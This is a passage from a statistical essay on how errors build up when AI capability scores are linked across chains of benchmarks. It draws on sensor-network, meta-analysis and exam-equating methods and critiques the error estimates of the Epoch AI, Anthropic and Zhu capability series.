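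*Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (Barooah and Hespanha, 2009) uses this rule for networks of sensors that can measure their positions only relative to nearby sensors. The rule holds for networks of any shape if the errors are independent and average zero, and if the analyst combines all the measurements by weighted least squares. That method picks the positions that best fit all the measurements, giving more weight to the precise ones. No other linear, unbiased method has a smaller error.

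Medical statisticians have the same problem when no trial has compared two treatments directly. *Network meta-analysis, electrical networks and graph theory* (Rücker, 2012) introduced the comparison with circuits to that field. *Network meta‐analysis and random walks* (Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 26 trials of 11 psychological treatments for depression. The trials directly compared only 20 of the 55 possible pairs, so any estimate for the other 35 has to go through treatments in between.

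In the ten-link chain, each link has an error of 2 points and the whole chain has a variance of 40. Now add one direct link between the two ends with a standard error of 4 points, twice that of an ordinary link. Its variance is 16, so the combined variance is

40 × 16/(40 + 16) = 11.4

Adding the direct link reduces the standard error from 6.3 points to 3.4. The direct link is noisier than any single link in the chain, but it spans ten of them, so it gets 71% of the weight and the chain gets 29%.

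In the earlier coin-toss example, the chain measured 108 points of progress when the true figure was 100. If the direct link gives 96, the combined estimate is 99.4. Because the ten links are equally precise, least squares spreads the correction of 8.6 points evenly over them, so each shrinks by about 0.9 points.

Davies and colleagues show that these weights equal the currents through the links when the network is treated as an electrical circuit, with one unit of current flowing in at one end and out at the other. The builders of a capability series could use this to find which links a claim depends on. In the example, a 1-point error in the direct link would move the estimated total by 0.71 points, while a 1-point error in any link of the chain would move it by 0.29.

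Under the resistance rule, an extra link never increases the error, however noisy it is. A direct link with an error of 6 points, the figure used earlier for a link that rests on one model, would still reduce the ten-link error to 4.4 points. But the rule assumes that the new link is unbiased and that the analyst knows its precision. If the 4-point link also had a bias of 10 points, the combined estimate would have a bias of 7.1 points and a typical total error of 7.9 points, which is worse than the chain alone.

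Unit errors follow the same rule when the analyst uses the logarithms of the conversion factors, which add along a chain. Ten links with unit errors of 10% each leave the overall factor uncertain by about 32%. A direct link that fixed the factor to within 20% would reduce that uncertainty to about 17%.

### Short extra links and long ones

Many short extra links can reduce the error as much as one long link. Suppose each benchmark in the ten-link chain also has a link to the one two places back, again with an independent error of 2 points. These nine extra links reduce the error between the ends to 3.1 points, slightly less than the 3.4 with the single long link. In a chain of forty links, however, the short extra links would leave an error of 5.8 points, while one direct link between the ends with an error of 4 points would leave 3.8.

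Barooah and Hespanha explain the difference by comparing three networks in which every point has six links. In the first, the points lie along a line and each is linked to its three nearest neighbours on either side. The variance still grows in proportion to distance, as in a simple chain, but more slowly. In a flat triangular grid it grows with the logarithm of distance, and in a three-dimensional grid it never exceeds a fixed limit. The grids offer many more routes between distant points than the line does.

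The network of AI benchmarks resembles a line because two tests can share informative models only if they are of similar difficulty. A test from 2019 therefore has no direct links to one from 2026, however many other tests exist. Adding benchmarks at each level of difficulty provides parallel routes and reduces the error, but if their number is limited, the error still grows with the square root of distance. To stop that growth, a series needs links that span long distances or measurements from outside the network.

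Exam programmes have tried short extra links. In their 2014 study, Liu and colleagues equated each new form to one, two or three old forms and averaged the resulting conversions. With one old form, scores drifted persistently, and their averages and spreads became more variable over time. Two or three old forms gave much more stable results, and Liu and colleagues recommend using multiple links whenever possible. Single-link conversions also drifted in the SAT data of Guo and colleagues.

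The resistance rule predicts that, in a long chain, linking each new form to the two previous forms instead of one divides the variance added per form by 5, and linking to the three previous forms divides it by 14. Real gains are probably smaller, because all the links to a new form use scores from the same group of test-takers and so share some error.

Wiberg compared single routes without averaging them and found that the direct link had the smallest error. The resulting recommendation to use the simplest plan seems to conflict with adding routes, but the resistance rule supports both findings. Under that rule, the shortest route is the best single route when all links are equally good, and adding a second route reduces the error further. Wiberg also notes that Liu and colleagues had only one real dataset and could not control its conditions, and suggests studying averaged routes next.

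Extra links also have a drawback, because each one requires an exam programme to reuse old questions, which future candidates may then know in advance. According to Wiberg, Kolen and Brennan therefore advise in their textbook against linking back to the same form too often. A benchmark that connects many others faces a similar risk, because developers have more reason to train for it and more time to do so.

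The textbook also advises keeping few links between successive forms. Wiberg's example of a bad plan equates the spring forms in one chain and the autumn forms in another, with a single bridge between the two. Comparing this spring's form with this autumn's might then mean going back through years of links to reach the bridge. An AI series would have the same weakness if its coding tests and general tests formed separate chains that met only at one old benchmark.

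### Fixed points at both ends

A direct link says how far apart the two ends of a chain are. If outside evidence gave the exact position of each end, every benchmark in the middle would have two estimates, one counted forward from the old end and one counted back from the new end. At link j of k, their variances are σ²j and σ²(k − j), and the rule for parallel routes gives

σ²j(k − j)/k

The standard error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is σ√k/2, half the error at the far end of a free chain. The table gives the standard error at several positions along the ten-link chain, counted from the old end.

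| Links from the old end | Chain alone | With a direct link of error 4 | With both ends known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 0 |

Neither remedy does much for benchmarks close to the old end, which had little accumulated error to begin with.

Fixed points at regular intervals would keep the error from growing with the length of the chain. With an exact fixed point every four links, the error at any benchmark would not exceed 2 points, even in a chain of a hundred links.

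Exact fixed points also remove a constant bias. If every link is 1 point too large, the forward estimate at the fifth link is 5 points too high and the backward estimate is 5 points too low, so their average is right. A bias that changes along the chain does not cancel completely. If only the first five links were 1 point too large, the average at the middle of the chain would still be 2.5 points too high.

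These gains require new evidence about the ends of the chain. Fixing scores by convention, as Epoch AI does for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, adds no such evidence.

The time that skilled people need for a task could provide outside evidence. METR's Time Horizon uses it to rate models, and an hour of human work can serve as a reference in both 2019 and 2026 without a chain of benchmarks between them. Suppose the estimated time horizon at each end of the chain is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling, that is an error of 2.9 points at each end, and the two errors combine to 4.1 points. Two fixed points this uncertain would be about as useful as the direct link with an error of 4 points.

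Human times also depend on who does the task and with what tools, and timing people becomes expensive when tasks take days or weeks. The conversion from doublings to points is estimated from models that were already on the index. If the relation changes as models improve, using it to fix the newest end of the scale would distort the scale.

### Joint fits and frozen scores

New links improve old estimates only if the analyst revises those estimates. A *joint fit* estimates all models and benchmarks at once, so every new score can affect every position. Epoch AI fits its index this way and warns that "values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed." In the coin-toss example, adding the direct link would move the fifth benchmark from 56 points to 51.7, closer to its true position of 50, even if nobody had retested any model near it.

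The alternative is to freeze published scores and place each new model relative to them. A 2026 post by the blogger datamager describes a series built this way from scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis reports a weighted average of benchmark scores, so its numbers fall whenever it adds harder tests. Its top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 at the time of the post, although the best models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

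Datamager instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and keeps old models' scores fixed, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,200 points. GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, and the best model at the time of the post scored 1,900. To test the method, datamager used archived copies of the leaderboard to replay four versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Adding new benchmarks did not change old scores, whereas one change of version had changed the official scores by about 30% on average.

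Old scores stay frozen "by construction," as datamager says, so they would have stayed the same even if every link had been wrong. The zero is therefore not evidence of accuracy. In a frozen version of the ten-link chain, measured progress would stay at 108 points whatever later evidence showed. The 30% change doesn't measure error either, because an average of harder tests should be lower.

A more informative part of the replay is that the old models' scores stayed within 1% when datamager measured them again with a new set of benchmarks. For a model at 1,900, that is up to 19 points, or two to three weeks of progress at the rates given in the post. This suggests that the two sets of benchmarks agree on those models. But if the same models also helped to set the difficulty of the new benchmarks, some of the agreement is automatic. The test also provides little evidence about errors that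 accumulate over many changes of benchmark.

Freezing scores lets people cite them without worrying that they will change, and a bad batch of new data cannot corrupt the older part of the series. Freezing also loses little accuracy when the extra links are short. If each benchmark takes the simple average of its links to the previous two and is never revised, the ten-link error is 3.3 points, compared with 3.1 for a joint fit.

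Freezing earlier benchmarks distorts the series more when a long link arrives late. Suppose the analyst has frozen the first nine benchmarks of the coin-toss chain, with the ninth at 100 points, and then obtains the direct link to the tenth. The best estimate for the tenth is 99.4, so the series would show a slight decline where models really gained 10 points, because all the accumulated correction falls on the last link. A joint fit would also lower the ninth benchmark, to 92.3, and show a gain of 7.1 points. Ignoring the direct link would avoid the false decline but leave the total 8 points too high.

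Freezing questions instead of models has a similar limit. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a fixed set of questions whose calibrated difficulties define a scale, and evaluators can add new questions to that scale later. Models outside the range of the original set are hard to place, so the method generates new questions near the limit of such a model's ability. Repeating this as models improve would create another chain, with drift starting at the edge of the original set.

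Small revisions to old scores in a joint fit are also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because there may be no new data that bear on them. But if old scores regularly move by more than their published margins of error, those margins are too small.

A joint fit can also disagree badly with a chain built from the same data. Kim, Gao and Kim (2017), in *Robust IRT Scaling*, put 45 sittings of a national licensing exam, from 1992 to 2014, on one scale. They started from the 2014 test and compared three methods. The first added the other tests one at a time. The second added most of the older tests in two large groups, which took far fewer steps. The third was a joint fit, but a single run for the 34 oldest tests failed, so they divided those tests into three blocks.

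The methods' results differed much more for older tests than for recent ones. For autumn 1992, the one-at-a-time method gave an average score of 514 and a failure rate of 10.5%, while the joint fit gave 425 and 24.4%. The joint fit's averages also fluctuated less from year to year.

Kim and colleagues could not explain the gap, and nobody knows the true 1992 average. Error accumulated over many steps is not an obvious explanation, because the method that used only two steps for the older tests gave almost the same 1992 average as the one that used many. The data may also not have fit the statistical model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found joint fits more accurate when the model is right, but less reliable when the tests measure several different abilities. The exam's content and question types had changed in 2009. AI benchmarks vary far more in content, so whether a joint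 fit achieves the precision calculated with the resistance rule depends heavily on whether one number can describe an AI model's capability.

### Loops as a check

When two routes connect the same pair of benchmarks, they form a loop, and their estimates should differ only by chance. A simple chain has no loops, so it can't be checked this way. In a connected network, the number of independent loops is the number of links minus the number of benchmarks, plus one. The depression trials make 20 direct comparisons among 11 treatments, which gives 10 independent loops.

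In the ten-link example, the chain gave 108 points and the direct link gave 96, a difference of 12. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, 40 + 16 = 56, so its standard error is 7.5 points. The difference is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. It would have to be almost 15 points to be significant at the usual 95% level.

Battauz (2022) developed a formal version of this check for exams. It tests whether the conversions obtained by two or more routes differ, in shift or unit, by more than random error alone would produce. A variant checks whether a chain that returns to its starting form leaves scores unchanged. In simulations, Battauz made two questions on each of two forms harder than the links assumed. Raising their difficulty by 0.4 moved the shift over a four-link chain from −0.76 to −1.08, and the test detected such errors more often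 as the number of examinees grew from 500 to 4,000 per form. Longer chains need larger samples because they have more random error, which makes these errors harder to detect. Links between AI benchmarks, with only a handful of overlapping models each, will often be too imprecise for the test to find any but large errors.

The test did find an error in the TIMSS data, where the two seven-link routes between booklets 1 and 8 gave different units. The two routes also gave opposite results for whether the pupils with booklet 1 or those with booklet 8 were better at mathematics on average. The probability of such a disagreement by chance was below 0.001.

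This error was visible because one route followed the order of the booklets and the other went against it, so the questions' position pushed the two estimates apart. In an AI series, both routes usually run from older tests to newer ones, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they share.

Comparing routes of very different lengths is a better way to check for bias. If every link, long or short, is 1 point too large, the ten-link chain overstates the gap by 10 points and the direct link overstates it by 1. The expected difference between the two routes is 9 points, but its standard error is 7.5, so a single loop would reveal the bias less than a quarter of the time.

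### Long links that AI permits

If a model's weights are available for download, researchers can test it on a benchmark written years after its release. Exam designers can't do the same with students from 1990, who are no longer the students they were then. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* points out that every language model can answer every question, which makes links through shared test-takers work better than in human testing, where few people can take every test.

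Running old models on new tests also avoids one of the biases that affect new models on old tests, because a model cannot have trained on a test created after its weights were fixed. Evaluators can give all the models the same prompts and tools, instead of collecting scores that different groups obtained under different conditions.

Researchers cannot run such tests on a model that its developer offered only through its own service and has since withdrawn. They have only the scores recorded while the model was available. They can prevent further losses by running each model on the newest benchmarks before its developer withdraws it.

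Relying on the models that are still available could bias a link. Epoch AI reports some evidence that models with downloadable weights are optimised more aggressively for benchmarks than other models are. If such models have inflated scores on the old test only, later models will be rated too high. Including closed models while they are still available would help detect this bias.

Floor and ceiling scores still limit how long a link can be, whether old models take new tests or new models take old ones. An old model may also fail a new test because it cannot follow the instructions or read a long enough prompt, and its score is then a poor measure of how difficult the tasks are. So for most pairs of benchmarks, rerunning old models adds overlapping models to short links but does not create long ones.

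Tests with a wide range of difficulty are the exception. WeirdML, for example, covers about 74 points between scores of 5% and 95%. Suppose nine old models and nine new ones take a test like this, and the groups are 50 points apart, which is five links of the ten-link chain. If the old models are as far below the test's difficulty as the new ones are above it, the old models will score about 12% and the new ones about 88%.

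With a spread of 4.2 points in how well the test suits each model, each group's average has an error of 1.4 points, and the difference between the groups has an error of 2.0. A 5% error in the slope would also change the gap by about 2.5 points. Together these give a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the five-link chain, and combining the two routes reduces it to 2.6. The estimate still depends on the assumed curve, which matters more for a gap of 50 points than for one of 10.

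## What the existing AI capability series show

The ten-link chain is hypothetical, and the real AI capability series are much shorter. Three of them come with a substantial account of their errors. Ho and colleagues built one, and Epoch AI uses their method for its index. An AI developer built another to track its own models, and an academic built the third to measure prices. All three use scores that Epoch AI collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent series would be.

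### Less than three years of well-connected data

Ho and colleagues included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Their dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about 7 per model and 35 per benchmark. Changing the minimum barely affected most capability estimates, but lowering it added more models with implausibly high or low estimates.

The benchmarks go back to 2016, but the main analysis includes only models from 2023 on. It covers a little under three years, in which the best models gained about 1.6 units at the estimated rate of 0.55 a year. That is roughly the range of one benchmark with a slope of 4. GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 11% and 89% on a benchmark with that slope and a difficulty halfway between them, so a single well-chosen test could compare them directly. At 1.8 years per link, the whole period contains fewer than two links,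 so the main series may be quite accurate, but that would be little evidence that long chains are accurate too.

Ho and colleagues left out earlier years because they had only a few models from 2019 to 2023, and their method needs many models with scores on benchmarks from overlapping periods. They also considered the early models less representative for forecasting.

The scores that connect old benchmarks to new ones are the most open to selective reporting. The current index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To cover the older and easier ones, Epoch AI added scores from developers' model cards and technical reports, and it acknowledges that developers may have chosen flattering results. Epoch AI's own evaluations and independent leaderboards reduce this problem, mainly for newer tests, because they report results whether good or bad.

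### Adding the years before 2023

As a check, Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis after adding about 100 earlier scores. These make up only 7% of the enlarged dataset, but the results for more than half of the period it covers depend on them.

| | Models from 2023 on | Earlier models included |
|---|---|---|
| Progress per year | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46) |
| Speed-up during 2024 | 1.95 times | about 1.7 times |
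| GPT-3 | not included | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 |

The early scores barely changed the recent models' positions on the scale. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by about 6%, from 1.05 units to 0.99. If all recent distances shrank by that much, the rate would fall from 0.55 to 0.52. Most of the drop to 0.42 must therefore come from the early years, when the series rises more slowly.

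One explanation is that progress was slower then. The main series supports this, since Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year up to April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. Suppose that frontier models appeared at even intervals and improved at those two rates until late 2025. A straight line fitted from the start of 2023 would then have a slope of about 0.55. If the slower rate also applied from 2019 to 2022, a line fitted from the start of 2019 would have a slope of about 0.40, which is close to the published 0.42. The early data therefore fit a steady pace up to 2024 and a faster one since, without an unusually slow period before 2023.

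The rival explanation is that weak early links have compressed the old end of the scale. The most likely place to see this is the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was estimated at 0.61 units, compared with 0.99 for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The two steps would be equal if GPT-3's estimate were 0.38 units too high.

An error of that size is possible if GPT-3's position depends on old tests with shallow slopes. WinoGrande, which sets the scale's zero and unit, has a slope of 1. The formula predicts scores on it of 73% for GPT-3, 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. If GPT-3's actual score were 68%, an estimate from WinoGrande alone would be about a quarter of a unit lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, the same 5-point error in the middle of the score range would move a model by only 0.05 units. GPT-3's estimate uses more than one test, so errors partly average out, but it is based on few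 scores.

These predicted scores also show how much the comparison depends on the assumed curve. Each step on WinoGrande is about 10 percentage points, but the logistic formula makes the later step 1.6 times as large because a point closer to the ceiling converts to a larger gain.

Guessing can also make the gaps between the oldest models look smaller than they are. WinoGrande offers two answers per question, so a model that guesses every time scores about 50%. Unless the analyst corrects for this, the formula puts that model at zero no matter how weak it is.

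The model labelled "GPT-3" in the data is text-davinci-001, a version tuned to follow instructions, which OpenAI made its default in January 2022. The original GPT-3 dates from mid-2020 and was probably less capable, so the step from it to GPT-4 was probably larger than 0.61 units. The choice of release date also determines whether progress looks faster before or after GPT-4. The 0.61-unit step works out to about 0.5 units a year if counted over the 14 months from January 2022, but about 0.2 if counted from mid-2020. The rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 0.4.

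Slower progress before 2024 is the better supported explanation for the fall in the average rate, because the slowness also appears in the well-connected years. The ratio of 1.6 between the two GPT steps is much less reliable.

### Why the trend's interval became narrower

Adding the sparse early data cut the width of the interval for annual progress from 0.22 units to 0.09. A reader might conclude that the longer series measures progress more precisely.

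Ordinary regression would produce about the same change from the longer period alone. For a given scatter and number of points, the width of the interval around a line's slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period. Going from 2.9 years to 6.9 would shrink a width of 0.22 to 0.09, even with no additional models. The published interval thus seems to reflect mostly the scatter of models around the line. As the coin-toss example showed, such scatter is a poor guide to the error that accumulates along a chain, and the early links are the most likely to contain a large error.

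The two intervals also barely overlap, and each central estimate lies outside the other interval. Moving the start date changed the estimate by more than a reader would expect from either interval. This is unsurprising if the pace changed in 2024, because there is then no single true slope to estimate. But neither interval is a margin of error for "the rate of AI progress" without a stated period.

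### The 5% rule for individual models

Ho and colleagues drew error bars for individual models differently, by moving each model's capability away from its best estimate until the loss, the total misfit between predicted and actual scores, had risen by 5%. They did the same for each benchmark's difficulty.

The 5% does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence. Suppose that the loss is a sum of N squared misses, each with a typical size of σ, so that it totals about Nσ². Raising it by 5% adds 0.05Nσ². Moving one model by z standard errors, with everything else in place, adds z²σ². Setting the two equal gives

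z = √(0.05N)

With 1,324 scores, z is about 8, so the bars would extend about eight standard errors in each direction, far more than the roughly two for a usual 95% interval. Adding scores for unrelated models would also widen the bars, because 5% of a larger total is a larger amount, even though nothing about the original model would have become less certain.

The fit typically misses a score by about 10 percentage points. A model with 7 scores, each near the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 4, has a standard error of about 0.04 units, so its error bar would extend about 0.3 units each way, or more than six months of progress.

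Error bars this wide can still leave out link errors. Suppose forty models lie beyond a link that rests on three overlapping models. Moving one of the forty by 0.1 units makes its predicted score worse on every benchmark it took. Moving all forty and their benchmarks by 0.1 leaves those predictions unchanged, because every difference C − D among them stays the same. Only the predictions for the three overlapping models get worse. The data may therefore constrain the position of the whole group less tightly than its size suggests.

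The bars include the link error only if the program refits the other values when one model moves, because the whole group can then shift with it. If the other values stay fixed, the bars show only how tightly a model's own scores constrain its value. Ho and colleagues write that they perturbed one model's capability and measured the distance between the original and perturbed sets of values, which fits either procedure.

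### The pull towards zero

The fit also penalises large parameter values, a technique called regularisation, to keep them from becoming extreme when there are few data. As a side effect, the penalty may shorten the distances that have the weakest support.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Let the penalty be 0.1 times the square of a distance, using the default strength of 0.1 that Ho and colleagues chose, and let n scores determine that distance. If one unit of capability changes each score by v, the fit recovers a share of the true distance equal to

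nv²/(nv² + 0.1)

In the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 4, v is 1, and a single score recovers 91% of the distance while ten scores recover 99%. At a score of 95%, where the curve is flatter, v is 0.19. One score then recovers 27% of the distance, three recover about half and ten recover 78%. A link made of a few near-ceiling scores could therefore be far too short.

The real fit is more complicated, and the direction of the effect is uncertain. Penalizing the slopes as well would flatten the benchmarks' curves, so the same difference in scores would imply a larger difference in capability.

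Ho and colleagues repeated the fit with different choices of anchor, the benchmark that fixes the zero and the unit, and found that capabilities and difficulties mostly changed very little. Without a penalty, this result would be automatic and would not test the links, since changing the anchor only re-expresses the same distances, as converting metres into feet does. A penalty can make the choice of anchor matter, because a penalty of a given strength has more effect on a scale with larger numbers. The small changes therefore suggest, indirectly, that the penalty does not distort the main series much. They offer less reassurance about the years before 2023, where the links are weaker.

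### Removing benchmarks at random

In a more demanding check, Ho and colleagues dropped some of the benchmarks at random and refit, repeating this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

Dropping a benchmark removes its links, so this check responds to link error and shows whether the result depends on one odd test. But the range of the refits matches the real uncertainty only if the analyst drops the right share of benchmarks. If the estimate behaves like an average over independent benchmarks, and each refit keeps a share f of them, the variance among the refits is 1/f − 1 times the variance from drawing a completely new set. That ratio is 1 when each refit keeps half the benchmarks, so the range is about right. It falls to 0.25 when each refit keeps four-fifths, which makes the range only half as wide as it should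 be, because the refits share most of their data. Ho and colleagues say only that they dropped "some fraction".

Removing benchmarks in this way does not eliminate errors that all of them share. If developers train harder for every test as it ages, for example, each random selection of benchmarks contains the same bias. The earlier comparison of targeted and other benchmarks addressed part of this problem but was too imprecise to settle it.

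### Intervals in the current index

Epoch AI now generates many sets of plausible values for its index, which give each model a 90% interval. All the values vary together, so if the data only weakly constrain a link, the models beyond it move as a group from one set to the next. The intervals should therefore include chance errors in the links. Epoch AI says the three kinds of value are so strongly correlated that a simple version of the program needs about 12,000 draws in each of its four runs. One would expect this correlation when benchmarks and models can shift together.

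The new method also removes the pull on distances by treating every capability and difficulty within a very wide range as equally plausible beforehand. The slopes still share information, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, whereas Ho and colleagues required only four scores of any size.

The intervals leave out error that the statistical model does not describe. The model treats each score's deviation as independent of the others, so scores from related AI models make the intervals too narrow, as they do for a single link. The statistical model also does not account for selective reporting, training aimed at particular tests, or changes in what capability means.

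Epoch AI measures its intervals relative to two models with fixed scores of 130 and 150, which narrows the intervals for models between them. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, scores 136.6 points, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. A model far below 130 has fixed models only above it, so its interval isn't narrowed in this way. If the data leave the true gap between the two fixed models uncertain by 5%, a model 40 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is fixed at 130, will be uncertain by 2 points for that reason alone.

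Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the interval for o1-mini covers more than four months of progress. A mix of tests that favoured reasoning models would exaggerate the difference between the two rates.

### Anthropic's version

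Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own series in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on that model's abilities and risks, uses the series to check whether the company's progress is speeding up, specifically whether AI assistance has begun to compress two years of progress into one.

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method and joined two sets of data to put them on one difficulty scale. The result covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic says the two sets have only a small number of models and evaluations in common, and warns that its scores are not comparable with those of the public index.

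The sparse join matters less for the company's main purpose than for comparisons with other developers. A shift error in the join moves all internal results together, so it cancels out in a comparison of two Claude models that Anthropic placed mainly through its internal tests. It does not cancel out if public benchmarks determined the positions of the older Claude models and internal benchmarks determined the positions of the newer ones. In that case, a unit error would also distort the comparison between earlier and later progress.

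The number of models in the join may also overstate the evidence. Anthropic counts different configurations of one model, such as with and without written-out reasoning, as separate models. Two configurations of the same model probably share most of their unusual strengths, so they provide less evidence about a link than two unrelated models would.

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

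A range this wide is natural when the later line covers only one, two or three releases. Suppose models arrive at equal intervals, each 4 points better than the last, but an error places the newest one 4 points too high. Progress then appears to be 2 times its true rate over the last interval, 1.5 times over the last two, and 1.33 times over the last three. An error in one model's position can thus look like a large change of pace, and the apparent change is largest when the breakpoint is most recent.

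Claude Mythos Preview's position is also the hardest to estimate. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, which Anthropic says makes its score more uncertain. A new model that does well on a few very hard tests could also get too high a score. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would inflate the score of any model that did well on them until results from later models corrected the error. Anthropic tested for a similar problem by refitting the series as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

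The error bars in the series come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. By the formula above, such bars are only about half as wide as the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, if the benchmarks are independent. If the benchmarks are related, the bars understate that uncertainty even more. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the new model's strengths. The refits do test the sparse join to some extent. If the join depended on three evaluations, about half of the refits would lose at least one of them. But every refit uses the same models, so the refits do not show what would happen with other overlapping models.

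Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. This is a better test than random removal because related benchmarks are likely to share an error, and removing them together removes that error from the fit. Anthropic reports that the ratio was relatively stable under these removals, but that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods. All three breakpoints show that progress sped up, and a factor of at least 1.86 is too large for a small error in the join to explain, but they do not establish the size of the speedup. Anthropic attributed the improvement to advances by its human researchers and concluded that the bend did not show AI doubling the pace of its research.

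### A price index that depends on the scale

Zhu (2026) built the newest of the three series, in *The Price of Intelligence*, to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. This requires comparing prices for the same quality, so the series measures quality using 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, all from Epoch AI's public collection.

The links in this series are unusually explicit. Zhu first fitted ten benchmarks that had enough scores from both before and after July 2024, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting everything else. This prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any error in the first fit carries over to the second.

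The standard errors of the capability estimates have a median of 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026. They are smaller for newer models because those models have scores on more tests, not because of drift, in which uncertainty would grow as the series goes back in time. Zhu could explain 13% of the variation in standard errors before accounting for the number of scores per model, and 69% after.

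The arithmetic of the model makes the same point. Zhu estimated a single noise level of 0.449 for every score, on a logarithmic scale. For a model with n scores on benchmarks as steep as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose slope is set to 1, the standard error is about

0.449/√n

This gives an error of 0.197 with about 5 scores and 0.097 with about 21. Having four times as many scores is enough to halve the error, without any accumulation along a chain. Running the 2024 models on more benchmarks would lower their standard errors but could leave the links between 2024 and 2026 unchanged.

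Accumulated drift would hardly appear in these figures anyway, partly because two years is about the length of one link. The second fit also treats the ten linking benchmarks as exactly known, so an error in them moves many models together without increasing any model's standard error. A 2026 model with fifty scores could have a tiny standard error and still be misplaced relative to every model from 2023.

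Zhu had expected the opposite pattern, with the least certain estimates for the strongest models because they saturate the tests. Anthropic reported that pattern for its newest model. Part of the disagreement arises because Zhu's model assumes that a score near 100% carries as much information about capability as a score near 50%, so saturation cannot make the estimates less certain. Frontier models also get more tests than others, but many near-perfect scores would not determine their capability as precisely as these standard errors imply.

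### What happened without six of the links

Zhu also tested whether the linking benchmarks measure the same thing over time. If a benchmark does, models of equal capability should do equally well on it whatever year they came out. After a correction for ceiling effects, six of the nine benchmarks with enough data failed this test: MMLU, WinoGrande, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag and the science-question set ARC. Leaked test questions in training data could cause this, though models from different years differ in other ways too. Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's publication would be a more direct test for leaks, but seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly all the models.

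Refitting the scale without those six benchmarks barely changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to alter the economic result. Taking the capability estimates at face value, prices at constant quality fell by about 59% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 with all ten benchmarks, and by about 32% without the six. A method that corrects for error in the estimates gave a similar change, from 53% to 30%. Under the method Zhu had specified in advance, the estimated annual fall went from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

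The comparison with and without the six benchmarks is the clearest evidence from real AI data that a series can rank models consistently while the measured distances between them change. Zhu expressed capability in standard deviations, which removes any uniform stretching of the scale, so the distances must have changed unevenly. The comparison does not show which version is right. The six benchmarks may have distorted the scale, or removing them may have weakened the links that held it together.

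The result is also relevant to the other series. WinoGrande, one of the six, sets the zero and the unit of Ho and colleagues' scale. Developers reported 40% of the scores on Zhu's ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others, so the scores that link one period to the next are about twice as likely to come from a company with an interest in the score. Zhu found a correlation of 0.93 between his scale and Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but both use many of the same scores and could share these errors.

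### Error against the number of links

None of the three series includes a measurement of how its error grows with the number of links. The random removals come closest, but they thin the whole network instead of lengthening the chain between two particular models.

An analyst could use the existing scores to test directly how error grows with the length of a chain. They would take two groups of models that share several benchmarks, such as those released around GPT-4 and those released around GPT-5, and estimate the gap between them from all the data. They would then hide the shared scores, so that only a chain of intermediate benchmarks connected the groups, and estimate the gap again. Repeating this with chains of two, three and four links would show how the difference from the first estimate grows. Growth with the square root of the number of links would suggest independent errors, and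 growth in direct proportion would suggest a bias. The test would miss any error common to every benchmark, because the estimate from all the data would contain it too. The links would also have to be shorter than usual, because the well-connected period is less than three years long.

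## How far back a linked series can reach

The *reach* of a series is the number of links it can go back before its error is too large to answer a given question. One series can have several reaches, because an error too large for estimating how fast AI improved may still be small enough to show that it did improve.

To calculate how far back a linked series can reach, an analyst compares the 95% margin of error, about two standard errors, with a limit that depends on the question. The series shows that capability rose if the margin is smaller than the measured rise. It shows how much capability rose if the margin is smaller than some acceptable share of the rise, such as half. It shows that the rate changed if the margin is smaller than the difference in progress between two stretches of the series.

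### Whether capability rose

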